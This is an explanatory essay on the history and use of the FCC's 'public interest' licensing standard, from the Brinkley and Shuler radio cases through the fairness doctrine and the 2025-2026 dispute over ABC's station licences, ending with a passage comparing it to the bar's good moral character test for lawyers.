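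Station owners had a lot to lose if their licences were not renewed. In 1926 a Commerce Department lawyer told senators that if an owner could not pass on the licence with the equipment, the equipment had only "a refuse value". Officials could therefore influence a broadcaster without punishing it. In 1961 Newton Minow, the FCC's chairman, gave a speech to station owners in which he called television a "vast wasteland". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Camelot and misuse of the public interest* quotes another part of the speech, in which he reminded them that their licences would come up for renewal and that "there is nothing permanent or sacred about a broadcast license". Kahn calls this kind of influence "regulation by raised eyebrow". A commissioner's speech, or a proposed rule that the FCC never adopts, can be enough to change what stations broadcast, though he admits that the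 effect is hard to measure.

Stations have rarely lost their licences over news coverage. Corn-Revere's *Fact Checking Without Facts* examines four cases from the past 77 years, all cited by a defender of the FCC's power to deny licences on such grounds, and finds that none rested on editorial judgement alone. In the main one, from 1975, the FCC found that the owner of several radio stations had ordered his staff to slant the news, but also that he had bribed local officials and lied to the commission. The small number of refusals may reflect restraint by commissioners or self-censorship by broadcasters, and the count alone cannot show which.

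### Goat glands, a crusading minister and seven words

John Brinkley bought his medical degrees from diploma mills and made a fortune implanting goat glands in men who hoped to recover their sexual vigour. His Kansas station, KFKB, was among the most popular in the country. Three times a day, on a programme called the "medical question box", he read out symptoms from listeners' letters and prescribed for people he had never examined. On 1 April 1930 he did this for forty-four patients and told all but ten of them to buy his own numbered remedies. Druggists paid a fee when they sold some of these remedies, and over three months the fees made up $27,856 of the station's $37,901 income.

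In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission voted three to two not to renew KFKB's licence, and the appeals court upheld the decision in February 1931. Judge Robb acknowledged that much of the programming was "entertaining and unobjectionable", but he found enough evidence that the question box endangered public health and that Brinkley ran the station for his own benefit. He reasoned that the commission had to consider the quality of a station's service because frequencies were limited, and that past conduct was a good guide to that quality. He rejected the argument from Brinkley's side that this was censorship, because nobody had inspected the programmes before broadcast.

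KFKB is a poor example of moralism, since the commission had good reason to think that Brinkley was hurting people. It is harder to explain why a radio regulator should have dealt with him. The harm involved neither interference nor concentrated control of the airwaves, and Kansas, which licensed doctors, eventually took away his medical licence. Brinkley went on reaching American listeners from Mexico for another decade. The case mattered more for later broadcasters, because Robb's definition of censorship left the commission free to judge any programme after it was broadcast.

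Robert Shuler was the minister of Trinity Methodist Church in Los Angeles and dominated its station, KGEF. *"Fighting Bob" Shuler and KGEF* (Orbison, 1975) recounts how he used it to attack city officials, judges, the bar association, the Catholic Church and Jews. At a hearing in 1931, an examiner took evidence from ninety witnesses and recommended renewing the licence, but the Federal Radio Commission overruled him and refused renewal. Judge Groner upheld the refusal in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932).

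Some of the evidence concerned definite wrongs. The California courts had found Shuler in contempt for trying to influence pending cases. He had also threatened to reveal something damaging about an unnamed prominent man unless he received a hundred dollars, and several people paid. But Groner also objected to broadcasters who "offend the religious susceptibilities of thousands" or "inspire political distrust and civic discord", and officials can describe almost any criticism of themselves as spreading distrust.

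Groner held that Shuler was free to say what he liked, subject to punishment if he abused that freedom, but had no right to a broadcasting licence. A newspaper publisher would have been much safer, because the year before, in *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court had stopped a state from closing down a paper for printing scandal. Shuler's misconduct was real, but the court also treated his offensive opinions as a reason to silence his station, and this part of the decision was moralism. The decision also suited the officials he had attacked, none of whom had to prove that he had libelled them.

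The commission could rely on the statutory ban as well as the public interest when it regulated sexual language. One afternoon in October 1973, the Pacifica Foundation's New York station WBAI played a twelve-minute monologue in which the comedian George Carlin repeated seven words that he said nobody could use on the air. A man who had heard it in his car with his young son complained. The FCC ruled that the language was indecent but imposed no penalty. It put the ruling in WBAI's licence file, where it could count against the station if more complaints came in.

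In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the ruling by five votes to four. Justice Stevens argued that broadcasting reaches people in their homes without warning and that even children too young to read can hear it. Like Robb, he held that the ban on censorship did not stop the commission from reviewing a programme after it went out. Congress had outlawed indecent language on the radio in 1927, so the FCC was not drifting from its mandate when it enforced that law. Protecting children is also a better reason than distaste, although the commission had no evidence that the monologue had harmed a child. The commission had been more lenient in 1964, when it renewed Pacifica's licences despite complaints about provocative programmes, reasoning that otherwise only bland ones would get on the air.

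### Commercial stations, colleges and cable

The commission's technical decisions probably affected what Americans heard more than its few refusals did. In July 1928 it made 164 stations justify staying on the air, and 62 of them disappeared. That November it reorganised the broadcast band into clear, regional and local channels. The clear channels were the most valuable because each gave one powerful station a large territory at night. Most of them went to commercial stations, many of which carried network programmes, while colleges often got only daytime hours or low power. The number of college stations fell by about half between 1927 and 1930, although it was already falling before the reallocation because many colleges could not afford to run them.

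In its Great Lakes decision of 1929, the commission justified favouring commercial stations by distinguishing "general public-service" stations, which offered something for everybody, from "propaganda stations", which existed to spread a particular set of beliefs. "There is not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought", the commissioners wrote, so believers of all kinds should seek time on the general stations. They conceded that the same reasoning might apply to advertisers, who also used the airwaves for private ends, but made an exception because advertising paid for the programmes. When the Chicago Federation of Labor asked for a better frequency and longer hours for its station, WCFL, the commission refused, and the federation lost its appeal in 1930.

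This policy helped the networks, but the commission also had engineering reasons for it. Fewer, stronger stations meant less interference and a better signal for farmers far from cities. Commercial stations did not always win. Education by Radio's *Radio Commission Defends Nebraska* (1932) reported that the commission had backed Nebraska Wesleyan University against an Omaha station that wanted the university's station off the air. In 1933 the Supreme Court upheld a decision to end the licences of two Illinois stations, one of them an NBC affiliate, in favour of a station in Indiana, which had less than its share of radio service.

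The industry's influence is easier to see in 1934, when Congress was writing the Communications Act. Senators Wagner and Hatfield proposed reserving a quarter of all broadcasting facilities for educational and other non-profit groups. Broadcasters fought the amendment, and Congress instead asked the new FCC to study the idea. The FCC advised against it in January 1935 because it expected commercial stations to give such groups ample airtime, but Kahn notes that they did not. The industry had worked for this outcome and benefited from it, but the result was not drift, because the industry had persuaded Congress as well as the commission.

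Three decades later the FCC protected television stations from cable. Cable companies had started by bringing television to towns with poor reception, and by the 1960s some were importing programmes from distant cities. The Communications Act did not mention cable. In its *Carter Mountain* decision of 1962, the FCC stopped a company from relaying more distant stations to cable systems in Wyoming because the competition might destroy the one local station. From 1966 it barred cable operators in the hundred largest television markets from importing distant signals unless they showed that this would serve the public interest. In 1968 the Supreme Court accepted that the FCC could regulate cable where this was "reasonably ancillary" to its responsibility for broadcasting.

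The FCC had a public reason for doing this. Anyone with an aerial could watch a local station free, and if the station lost its audience to cable and closed, people without cable would lose that service. But the Supreme Court had said in 1940 that harm to an existing station was not in itself a reason to refuse a competitor a licence. The FCC was relying on a prediction, and existing stations gained from the restrictions whether or not the prediction was right. The commission had dropped most of the restrictions by 1980, after its own research found that cable did broadcasters little harm. This looks more like capture than the 1928 reallocation does, although commissioners who were honestly wrong about the future of local television might have written the same rules.

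### The fairness doctrine and the White House

In 1949 the FCC announced what became known as the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover controversial issues of public importance and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. Congress had required equal treatment of candidates, but the commission derived this wider duty from the public interest standard. The FCC relied on complaints to enforce the doctrine, so anyone with enough staff to monitor the radio could cause trouble for a station by filing them.

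The Competitive Enterprise Institute summarises a 1975 article by Fred Friendly, a former head of CBS News, who found that President Kennedy's strategists had monitored right-wing stations that opposed the nuclear test-ban treaty and prompted the treaty's supporters to demand time to reply. The White House and the Democratic National Committee then extended the method to right-wing commentators in general. For the 1964 election, the committee raised about $200,000 for the project. One consultant said they hoped to make challenges to broadcasters "so costly to them that they would be inhibited". Participants counted 1,700 free broadcasts that year.

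People outside the commission exploited the rule for political ends, while the FCC could defend it as neutral. It is uncertain how much speech this silenced. Inserra (2026) writes in *The FCC's Public Interest Notice Is a House of Cards* that the Kennedy administration helped drive hundreds of conservative broadcasters off the air. Friendly's figures are for replies broadcast, not programmes lost, and the claim that stations became more timid came from a participant with reason to boast. Still, lawyers and free airtime would often have cost a small station more than the fee it received for carrying a commentator, which gave it a reason to drop him.

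Richard Nixon's White House put pressure on the three television networks. According to Inserra, his officials found the broadcasters "almost apologetic" and believed ABC would do whatever they asked. The *Washington Post* was a harder target because newspapers need no licence, but its parent company also owned television stations. In September 1972, as the *Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, Nixon told aides in a recorded conversation that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its licences. Within months, four groups, some with members close to Nixon, challenged the licence renewals of the company's two Florida stations.

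The stations kept their licences, but the company spent more than a million dollars defending them and its share price fell sharply. Nobody has proved that Nixon organised the challenges, and local businessmen had their own reasons for wanting a profitable station. The law let anyone apply for a licence up for renewal, so a hostile president could benefit from the process without giving orders to the FCC.

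### The case for the standard

The commission also used its power against the largest company in radio. NBC ran two national networks, and in 1941 the FCC adopted rules that restricted the contracts by which networks controlled their affiliates and made it impractical for one company to keep both networks. NBC sued. In *NBC v. United States* (1943), Justice Frankfurter upheld the rules and rejected the idea that the FCC could deal only with engineering. He gave the example of a town with room for two stations, in which one man obtained both licences and broadcast the same programmes on each. The stations would not interfere with each other, but one of the two frequencies would be wasted.

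NBC sold one of its networks, which became ABC. Legislators in 1926 had feared such concentration, and the rules hurt the dominant firm, so the case is evidence against both drift and capture. Frankfurter also wrote that Congress had not authorised the FCC to choose among applicants by their political, economic or social views. Inserra nevertheless blames the decision for later abuses, because Frankfurter gave the commission the task of determining the "composition" of the traffic on the air. The ruling was about network contracts, but this wording gave support to officials who wanted to regulate programmes.

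In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), all the Supreme Court justices who took part upheld the fairness doctrine as constitutional. In 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, carried an attack by the right-wing preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a critical book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time. Justice White reasoned that if a hundred people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to exclude ninety, and it can require the ten licensees to let others be heard. He put the audience's right to hear different views above the licensee's right to decide what to broadcast.

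White added that the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine led broadcasters to cover less controversy. The Court did not know how politicians had been using the doctrine, or that Cook's complaint had grown out of the Democrats' campaign, which Friendly revealed six years later. The campaign does not refute White's argument about scarcity, because Cook wanted to answer a public attack by Hargis, and listeners heard more than they otherwise would have.

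The best evidence for the standard comes from Jackson, Mississippi, where about 45 per cent of the people in the television station WLBT's service area were Black. In 1955 the FCC received a complaint that the station had cut off a network programme during an appearance by the NAACP's chief lawyer and displayed a sign blaming cable trouble. Another complaint was that the station had broadcast a programme supporting segregation and refused opponents airtime. In 1964 the United Church of Christ's communications office and two Black residents asked the commission not to renew the licence. The FCC refused to recognise them as parties because they had suffered neither electrical interference nor economic injury, and it renewed the licence for a year.

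The federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1966. Judge Warren Burger wrote that the FCC could no longer assume it always represented listeners effectively by itself, and he ordered it to hold a hearing and let representatives of the audience take part. The FCC held the hearing and renewed the licence again. In 1969 Burger found that the FCC had treated the viewers as adversaries and put an unfair burden on them. He cancelled the renewal and told the FCC to invite new applicants. A non-profit group with Black and white directors took over the station in 1971.

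WLBT had used a scarce channel to keep one side of a public dispute off the air, and its viewers would have had no legal complaint if the station had owed them no duty. The case also counts against the commission, which had twice sided with the station. The public interest standard worked in Jackson because outsiders could enforce it in court, which earlier viewers could not do.

### Coase's objection

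The economist Ronald Coase thought Congress had misunderstood the problem, because almost everything people want is scarce and prices usually decide who gets it. In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), he accepted that two stations on the same frequency in the same place would ruin each other's signals. In a passage quoted by Moss and Fein, he compared this to a piece of land, which nobody can use for growing wheat and as a parking lot at the same time. Landowners avoid the conflict because each has an exclusive right to a plot and can sell it. The government could create similar rights to frequencies, sell them, and leave courts to deal with trespassers.

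Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011) explain in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that Coase separated the decision about who may use a frequency from the decision about how they may use it, which regulators had combined. An owner could accept some interference from a neighbour in return for payment if the extra broadcasts were worth more than the lost signal. The government did not need to prevent all interference or compare the merits of programmes. Coase asked readers to imagine a federal commission that selected who could publish newspapers in each town. Americans would immediately reject it as a violation of press freedom, and he saw no essential difference between newspapers and broadcasting in this respect.

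Congress may have been less confused than Coase supposed. Hazlett, in earlier work that Moss and Fein discuss, pointed to *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, a 1926 case in which an Illinois judge protected an established Chicago station from a newcomer on a nearby frequency. Courts were beginning to create property rights in frequencies, and Congress deliberately stopped them. Hazlett thinks this was part of a bargain in which existing broadcasters accepted public interest licensing in return for protection from new competitors, and politicians gained influence over radio.

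Moss and Fein agree that legislators knew what they were doing, but think many feared that a rich buyer could acquire enough frequencies to dominate political debate, and that opponents could not start new stations as they could start new newspapers. They compare a market in frequencies to a market in votes, which would also be efficient in the economist's sense. Congress also banned foreign control of stations, which is hard to explain as a favour to the industry because it did nothing for existing owners who might have wanted to sell to foreigners.

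This reply is a good answer to the claim that radio was no different from land, but it does less to justify what the commission did to KGEF. Congress could have sold frequencies and limited how many each company could own, without requiring any official to judge Shuler's sermons. Coase's scheme, however, offered little to Black viewers in Jackson. An owner who had bought the channel outright could have kept excluding them for as long as he could afford to, whereas under licensing they eventually got WLBT's licence taken away.

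Experts and broadcasters met Coase's proposal with hostility and ridicule. In 1993 Congress let the FCC auction licences, and by the end of 2008 it had sold 27,484 of them for $52.6 billion, mostly for services such as mobile phones. Congress at first excluded radio and television. In *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, Hazlett gives regulators' special interest in influencing broadcasting as one reason for the long delay. The auctions proved Coase right that the government could sell rights to the airwaves, but they did not test how selling television channels with no obligations attached would affect political debate.

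### The repeal of 1987

By the 1980s the FCC itself preferred to rely on the market. Mark Fowler, its chairman from 1981, wanted it to defer as far as possible to broadcasters' judgement about what audiences wanted. The commission dropped its guidelines on advertising time and on how much news and public affairs programming a station should carry. It also cut the renewal form to the size of a postcard. In 1985 it concluded that the fairness doctrine made stations avoid controversial subjects, a possibility White had left open in *Red Lion*.

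In 1987 Congress passed a bill to write the fairness doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it in June. That August the FCC abolished the doctrine in a case about a Syracuse television station that had carried advertisements for a nuclear power plant. The commissioners said the doctrine violated the First Amendment and no longer served the public interest. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1989 on the second ground and did not decide the first. The commission had created the doctrine under its open-ended mandate and could end it in the same way, even though both houses of Congress had just voted to keep it.

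Inserra credits the repeal with the rise of conservative talk radio. The timing fits, although music was also moving from AM to FM in those years, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. The repeal removed a rule that had generated more than 60,000 complaints in 1970 alone, according to one report, but it did not change the statute the rule came from.

Scholars still disagree about whether that breadth is a defect. Krasnow and Goodman call it the "genius" of the public interest standard because it lets policy change with technology, though they also argue that new technology is a reason to rely more on broadcasters and the market. Goodman was then a lawyer for the broadcasters' national association. Hazlett told Reason's *Brendan Carr Says Networks Must Serve the 'Public Interest'* that the standard is "not really a standard because it doesn't tell you what they can't do".

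After 1987, stations still needed the FCC's approval to renew or transfer a licence, and the FCC still had to decide whether approval would serve the public interest. The equal-time rule for candidates and the ban on indecency remained, as did a policy against deliberately distorting the news, which the commission had developed without a specific statute. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Rachel Goodman points out that the ban on censorship has not stopped the FCC from taking action on a station's licence over programmes it has already aired, as Robb had allowed in 1931. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, would use these powers in his dispute with ABC.

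## The Federal Communications Commission and ABC's licences, 2025 to 2026

The FCC licenses individual stations, not networks. ABC and its parent, the Walt Disney Company, own eight television stations, including those in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. The stations' licences were due to expire between 2028 and 2031, but in April 2026 the commission ordered all eight to apply for renewal within thirty days. ABC sued, and in November a federal judge stopped the review, finding that the FCC was probably punishing the network for its programmes.

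### Pressure without an order

On 17 September 2025, in the podcast interview in which he offered "the easy way or the hard way", Brendan Carr discussed what Jimmy Kimmel had said on ABC after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. ABC's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) quotes him as saying next that the companies could "find ways to take action on Kimmel", or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". ABC took the show off the air that day, and President Trump congratulated the network. When Kimmel returned within a week, Trump wrote that "we're going to test ABC out on this".

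Carr had issued no order, so ABC had no ruling to challenge. Lawyers call this jawboning, which the Knight Institute defines as government pressure on an intermediary to censor someone else's speech. It works because the intermediary usually has more to lose than the speaker. Unlike Kimmel, the stations that carry him have licences to lose.

The commission can also influence broadcasters through mergers, because a company that buys stations needs its approval and usually wants it quickly. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes. Such promises are formally voluntary, and a company that has just got its deal has little reason to contest them in court. ABC complained that the FCC had let merging companies settle concerns about their diversity policies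 but had given Disney no similar chance.

The commission also used a more definite rule, the equal-time requirement for political candidates. Congress exempted genuine news interviews from it, and in 2002 the FCC ruled that ABC's daytime talk show *The View* qualified. In February 2026, after the show interviewed James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, FCC staff opened an inquiry into ABC's Houston station. A month later the commission ordered ABC to seek a new ruling on the exemption.

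According to ABC, the show then passed over several candidates and dropped clips it would otherwise have broadcast. No candidate appeared on it between the start of the inquiry and the lawsuit in August. ABC had a motive to stress this because it needed to show harm, but the guest list is public. If the account is right, the chilling effect came months before anyone ruled on whether the show had broken the law.

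### The news distortion policy

Trump complained in March 2026 about news coverage of the Iran war. Carr reposted the complaint and told broadcasters running "hoaxes and news distortions" that they "have a chance now to correct course before their license renewals come up". He added that they would lose their licences if they did not operate in the public interest.

In 1985 a federal appeals court described the FCC's news distortion policy as extremely limited in scope. A complainant needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as an instruction from a manager, that the station meant to slant the news or mislead. Inaccurate or one-sided coverage is not enough. ABC argued that nobody had produced such evidence about the war coverage, and Carr's post cited none.

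The policy makes it hard for the FCC to punish a station but easy to keep a complaint open. After ABC News hosted the September 2024 presidential debate, a conservative group, the Center for American Rights, accused ABC's Philadelphia station of favouring Kamala Harris. The FCC's enforcement staff dismissed the complaint on 16 January 2025, writing that the agency should not be a "free-roving arbiter of truth in journalism". Six days later, with Carr now chairman, the staff reinstated it, saying the dismissal had been premature. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, predicted that the investigation would never end, because "the process is the punishment". The complaint was still pending in August 2026.

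On the day officials dismissed that complaint, they also dismissed a petition against the renewal of a Fox station's licence in the same city. The filings differed, since the complaint sought a reprimand and the petition sought the loss of a licence, but the FCC reopened only the one against a network the president disliked.

Smaller broadcasters may yield to pressure sooner. The FCC investigated KCBS, a California radio station, over its reporting on immigration agents. The Associated Press, which ABC quotes, found that the station demoted a popular anchor and reduced its political programming.

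### Calling in the licences

On 23 April 2026 Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had "a glow like an expectant widow". Soon afterwards an armed man tried to get into a Washington dinner for journalists. On 27 April Donald Trump described the joke as a call to violence and demanded that ABC fire Kimmel. The next day the FCC called in ABC's licences.

The chief of the FCC's Video Division signed the two-page early renewal order (2026). He wrote that the FCC had been investigating ABC's stations for possible violations of its rules, including the ban on discrimination. A regulation lets the FCC demand an early renewal application when it considers one "essential to the proper conduct" of an investigation. The review would also let the FCC check whether ABC had met its "public interest obligations more broadly".

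This second purpose greatly widened the inquiry, because a review of the public interest has no definite subject. The FCC's notice of 29 May 2026 had described the discrimination inquiry as whether ABC had hired, promoted, paid or given opportunities to people on the basis of race, gender or other protected characteristics. Conservative groups soon petitioned the FCC to refuse renewal because of the network's alleged bias, as the Reporters Committee, a press freedom group, pointed out. In July ABC declined to broadcast a presidential address live, and Trump called for its licences during the speech. Carr then said that the commission would weigh ABC's decision in the renewal proceedings, although the decision had nothing to do with hiring.

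The discrimination inquiry began before the quarrel over Kimmel. Carr announced it in March 2025, six months before the podcast, and the FCC has long had rules against employment discrimination. By August 2026 Disney had answered more than 600 requests and handed over more than 12,900 pages. Carr told Congress that Disney's answers had been "deficient, nonresponsive, and disingenuous", which, if true, gave the commission a reason to take further action.

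It is harder to see why the FCC needed renewal applications. ABC pointed out that these are standard forms that would reveal little about hiring, and that the FCC normally deals with uncooperative companies by proposing a fine. The law also forbids the commission to renew a licence more than thirty days before it expires. So for years the review could stay open or end badly for ABC, but it could not end with renewed licences. The stations could keep broadcasting in the meantime.

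ABC said that the FCC had not used the early renewal rule for more than half a century, with one exception. That exception came the day before the ABC order, when the commission called in the licences of a company named Bridge News. ABC's lawyers cited a law firm's report that many observers suspected the FCC of creating a precedent. The Bridge News order could equally suggest that officials had been planning to revive the rule before Trump's post, which would weaken the inference from timing that the ABC order was retaliation. But Trump had been demanding ABC's licences since 2024, so the evidence of retaliation was not limited to the timing of events in April.

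A better comparison is Sinclair, another owner of television stations. According to Free Press, an advocacy group that opposed the review, Sinclair agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 to settle a federal race discrimination case, and Carr did not call in its licences. This shows that the FCC did not treat evidence of discrimination as enough to trigger early renewal, although a settled case differs from a dispute over documents.

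### A privilege with duties

On 28 May, *FCC Reminds Broadcasters of Their Public Interest Obligations* (FCC, 2026) set out at length Carr's case for supervising broadcasters, which does not depend on the hiring inquiry. The argument starts from the scarcity of frequencies, as *Red Lion* did, and adds that broadcasters pay the government nothing for spectrum that sells for billions at auction. In return, they accept duties to their local communities. Newspapers and streaming services have no such duties because the government does not choose who may publish. The FCC quoted *Red Lion* to argue that a licence confers "only the temporary privilege" of using a frequency.

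Much of this is settled law. The commission relied on Warren Burger's 1969 decision in the Jackson case, which called broadcasters the temporary trustees of a public resource. Carr had said that talk radio did not need the same attention as television over equal time. The commission's reason for the difference was that there are far fewer television stations and they have legal protections that radio lacks. But the equal-time law applies to both.

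The argument establishes that broadcasters owe duties, but not who decides what those duties are. The viewers in Jackson complained that a station had kept one side of a dispute off the air, whereas Trump complained that ABC criticised him. A duty to serve the public does not include a duty to please the president. Court rulings differ on how the public interest standard fits with the statute's ban on censorship. The FCC quoted a 1983 appeals court decision that its licensing power includes the power to judge programmes, while ABC relied on a 2002 ruling from the same court that the general standard does not let the commission regulate programme content.

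In the notice, the FCC also encouraged broadcasters to review their operations, reminded them that it considers the public interest when they sell stations as well as when they renew licences, and listed the available penalties. These included short-term renewal, a hearing and early renewal, for which it cited the order against ABC.

### The lawsuit and the injunction

ABC sued on 18 August 2026. The FCC denied that the discrimination inquiry was a pretext. *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit* (Jacobson, 2026) quotes the agency's lawyers, who wrote that the "impetus" for early renewal was the need for more information. They also argued that the case was in the wrong court, because Congress lets only federal appeals courts review FCC orders. A network that had to wait for a final order before seeking review might wait for years.

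The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* shows that the campaign committees of the House and Senate Republicans supported the FCC. The libertarian Cato Institute and the consumer group Public Knowledge joined a brief for ABC. Mark Fowler, the chairman who had cut back the FCC's supervision of programmes in the 1980s, gave evidence for ABC that the document requests were unusual. After a hearing on 6 October, Judge Loren AliKhan let the FCC file a further brief on its other tools for obtaining documents. According to Law360's *FCC Using 'Excuses' To Threaten Licenses, ABC Says*, ABC then argued that the commission had in effect admitted that the hiring inquiry could not justify early renewal.

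A retaliation claim concerns an official's motive, so a step that the law otherwise permits can still violate the First Amendment. ABC had to show three things:

1. It had engaged in speech that the Constitution protects.
2. The government had responded with something that would deter a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking again.
3. The speech had caused the response.

If a plaintiff shows that its speech was a motivating factor, the government has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

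On 25 November AliKhan, a Biden appointee, granted a preliminary injunction against the early review and refused to dismiss the suit. ABC's programmes were plainly speech. On deterrence, she called the possible loss of the licences "existential" and held that the review alone was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", according to Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026). On causation, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) quotes her description of a "call-and-response" between Trump and Carr. She wrote, "This is not a close case", and thought it "no coincidence" that the proceedings began the day after Trump's post.

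Carr's public statements therefore helped ABC win. An official who cited only the hiring inquiry and said nothing about Kimmel or the war would have been much harder to stop.

AliKhan refused ABC's broader request for an order forbidding "any actions, formal or informal" to coerce its editorial decisions (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). She said ABC had not specified what future threats it feared beyond the early review. A judge has to be able to tell whether someone has disobeyed an order, which is difficult if the order covers every hint an official might drop. But the podcast interview and the March post were informal pressure of this kind, and the injunction would not prevent more of it.

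AliKhan found that ABC was likely to succeed, but the injunction is not a final judgment, and the FCC can still contest the facts and the law. Its spokesperson called the decision "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" and said the agency expected to prevail. The first reports, on 25 and 26 November, mention no appeal.

The evidence that the FCC used its licensing power politically is strong, even without a final ruling. The chairman publicly tied licences to coverage that the president disliked, and the commission did not pursue comparable cases against other broadcasters. Industry capture does not explain these actions, because the FCC was threatening one of the largest companies it regulates. Whether this is also drift depends partly on what later chairmen do. The Kennedy and Nixon White Houses exploited the same licensing system, but in this case the head of the agency made the threats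 himself, over more than a year.

### Proposals to change the standard

Some critics would keep the standard but make the FCC say in advance what it requires. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, argued in the renewal proceedings that the commission cannot refuse a licence without fair notice, and that courts require even clearer notice when speech is at risk. Under that rule, Carr could not have held ABC to a duty to carry a presidential address unless the FCC had stated the duty before ABC declined to carry one.

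In November 2025, former FCC chairmen and commissioners from both parties petitioned the agency to repeal its news distortion policy, and Carr refused. According to *This Week in Regulation for Broadcasters* (2026), former chairs, commissioners and staff asked a federal appeals court in spring 2026 to compel the FCC to act, presumably on that petition. The commission could drop the policy as it dropped the fairness doctrine, but a later commission could bring it back.

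Only Congress can change the standard itself. In 1996 it required the FCC to renew a licence if the station had served the public interest, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse. This gave broadcasters more security but left "the public interest" undefined. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the committee overseeing the FCC, had called the agency's threats against ABC "dangerous as hell". At a hearing in December 2025 he said that the public interest standard had outlived its usefulness and that Congress should reform it.

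The most thorough reform would end the FCC's general power over programmes and treat broadcasters like newspapers. The commission acknowledged in its May notice that Congress could have chosen this model. Carr would then have been unable to threaten licences over Kimmel's jokes or the war coverage, but viewers like those in Jackson would also have lost their means of challenging a station. The equal-time law and the ban on employment discrimination would remain unless Congress repealed them too. The inquiries into *The View* and Disney's hiring relied on those narrower rules, so a chairman could still use them to investigate ABC and leave its competitors alone.

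## The good moral character test for lawyers

Every US state requires people who want to practise law to prove their "good moral character" first, much as a television station has to satisfy the FCC that renewing its licence would serve the public interest. But the committees that judge future lawyers ask about their private lives and mostly work in secret, whereas the FCC judges programmes that anyone can watch.

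Lawyers look after other people's money and secrets, and judges rely on them to tell the truth, so the good moral character test exists to keep out people who would cheat clients or mislead courts. Swisher (2008), in *The Troubling Rise of the Legal Profession's Good Moral Character*, quotes the best-known statement of this aim. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1957 that the profession must demand "truth-speaking" and "the strictest observance of fiduciary responsibility", meaning loyalty to the people whose affairs a lawyer manages. The test also serves the profession's interest in its own image, which Swisher thinks is the only purpose of most of the test.

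### How a committee screens an applicant

State courts control admission to the bar but leave most of the work to boards of bar examiners. Employees check the applications, and lawyers appointed by the court or the state bar help decide difficult cases. Levin describes the usual steps in *Rhode Was Right (About Character and Fitness)*. The applicant first fills in a form. Many states use one written by the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which also produces bar exams. This form has 36 pages and 45 questions, some in several parts. Bar authorities treat crime and fraud as relevant, but also cheating at university, neglect of debts and "evidence of mental or emotional instability". If an answer worries the examiners, they investigate further, interview the applicant and occasionally hold a formal hearing.

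The applicant bears the burden of proof throughout, so the board can reject someone over an unresolved doubt. A rejected applicant can ask the state's highest court to overrule the board, but some courts defer heavily. Georgia's supreme court upholds a rejection if "any evidence" supports it.

Few applicants face proceedings over their character. In Minnesota, about 1 per cent meet the character committee. In Arizona, 4.8 per cent of applicants went through informal proceedings in 2021, and the state refused one person.

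### Rhode's study of 1985

The most influential study of the test is *Moral Character as a Professional Credential*, which the legal ethics scholar Deborah Rhode published in 1985. She interviewed bar examiners across the country and reviewed their questions, admission figures and published court decisions. Examiners had refused about 0.2 per cent of applicants on character grounds, and 41 per cent of jurisdictions had refused nobody.

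Rhode found little agreement about what counted as bad character, and some jurisdictions had no written criteria. Examiners asked applicants about their "lifestyle" and consensual sex, and she considered these questions intrusive and a waste of time. A local committee in Michigan declined to approve an applicant who had broken a fishing licence law ten years earlier. At about the same time, other examiners in the state admitted one person convicted of molesting a child and another convicted of conspiring to bomb a public building.

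The examiners also gathered a lot of information they did not find useful. Most told Rhode that comments from an applicant's employers helped "only rarely" or "virtually never". Applicants had to supply references too, but almost all of them could find somebody to write one.

Rhode argued that the character inquiry came "both too early and too late": too early because most applicants had not yet faced the pressures of legal practice, such as holding a client's money while their firm was failing, and too late because they had already spent years and large sums on law school, which made examiners reluctant to reject them. She wanted states to spend less on screening and more on disciplining lawyers who misbehaved. She also warned against reading too much into the low refusal rate, since it leaves out people who never applied because they expected to fail.

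### Immigrants, radicals and unmarried couples

Legislatures first required good character of lawyers in the mid-seventeenth century, when many colonists thought of lawyers as bloodsuckers. For a long time the requirement had little effect. Swisher reports almost no published cases from the nineteenth century in which anyone failed it. States excluded women openly, so they did not need a character test to do it. In 1873 the US Supreme Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a law license, and Justice Joseph Bradley wrote in a separate opinion that women's "natural and proper timidity and delicacy" made them unfit for many occupations.

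States began serious enforcement in the 1920s, and by 1927 most had introduced interviews, questionnaires, committees or similar measures. Swisher, drawing on Rhode's history, attributes much of this to alarm at the number of Eastern European immigrants entering the profession, and later to lawyers' wish for fewer competitors during the Depression. At an early conference of bar examiners, a former chairman of the American Bar Association's section on legal education conceded that an applicant might show "wonderful character evidence" even if "his parents were born in Russia". In 1932 the examiners' journal published an article on "the problem of the bootlegger's son", which pointed out that the bar was overcrowded and had plenty of candidates whose character nobody questioned. An examiner who reasons this way can reject an applicant without any evidence that the applicant would cheat a client.

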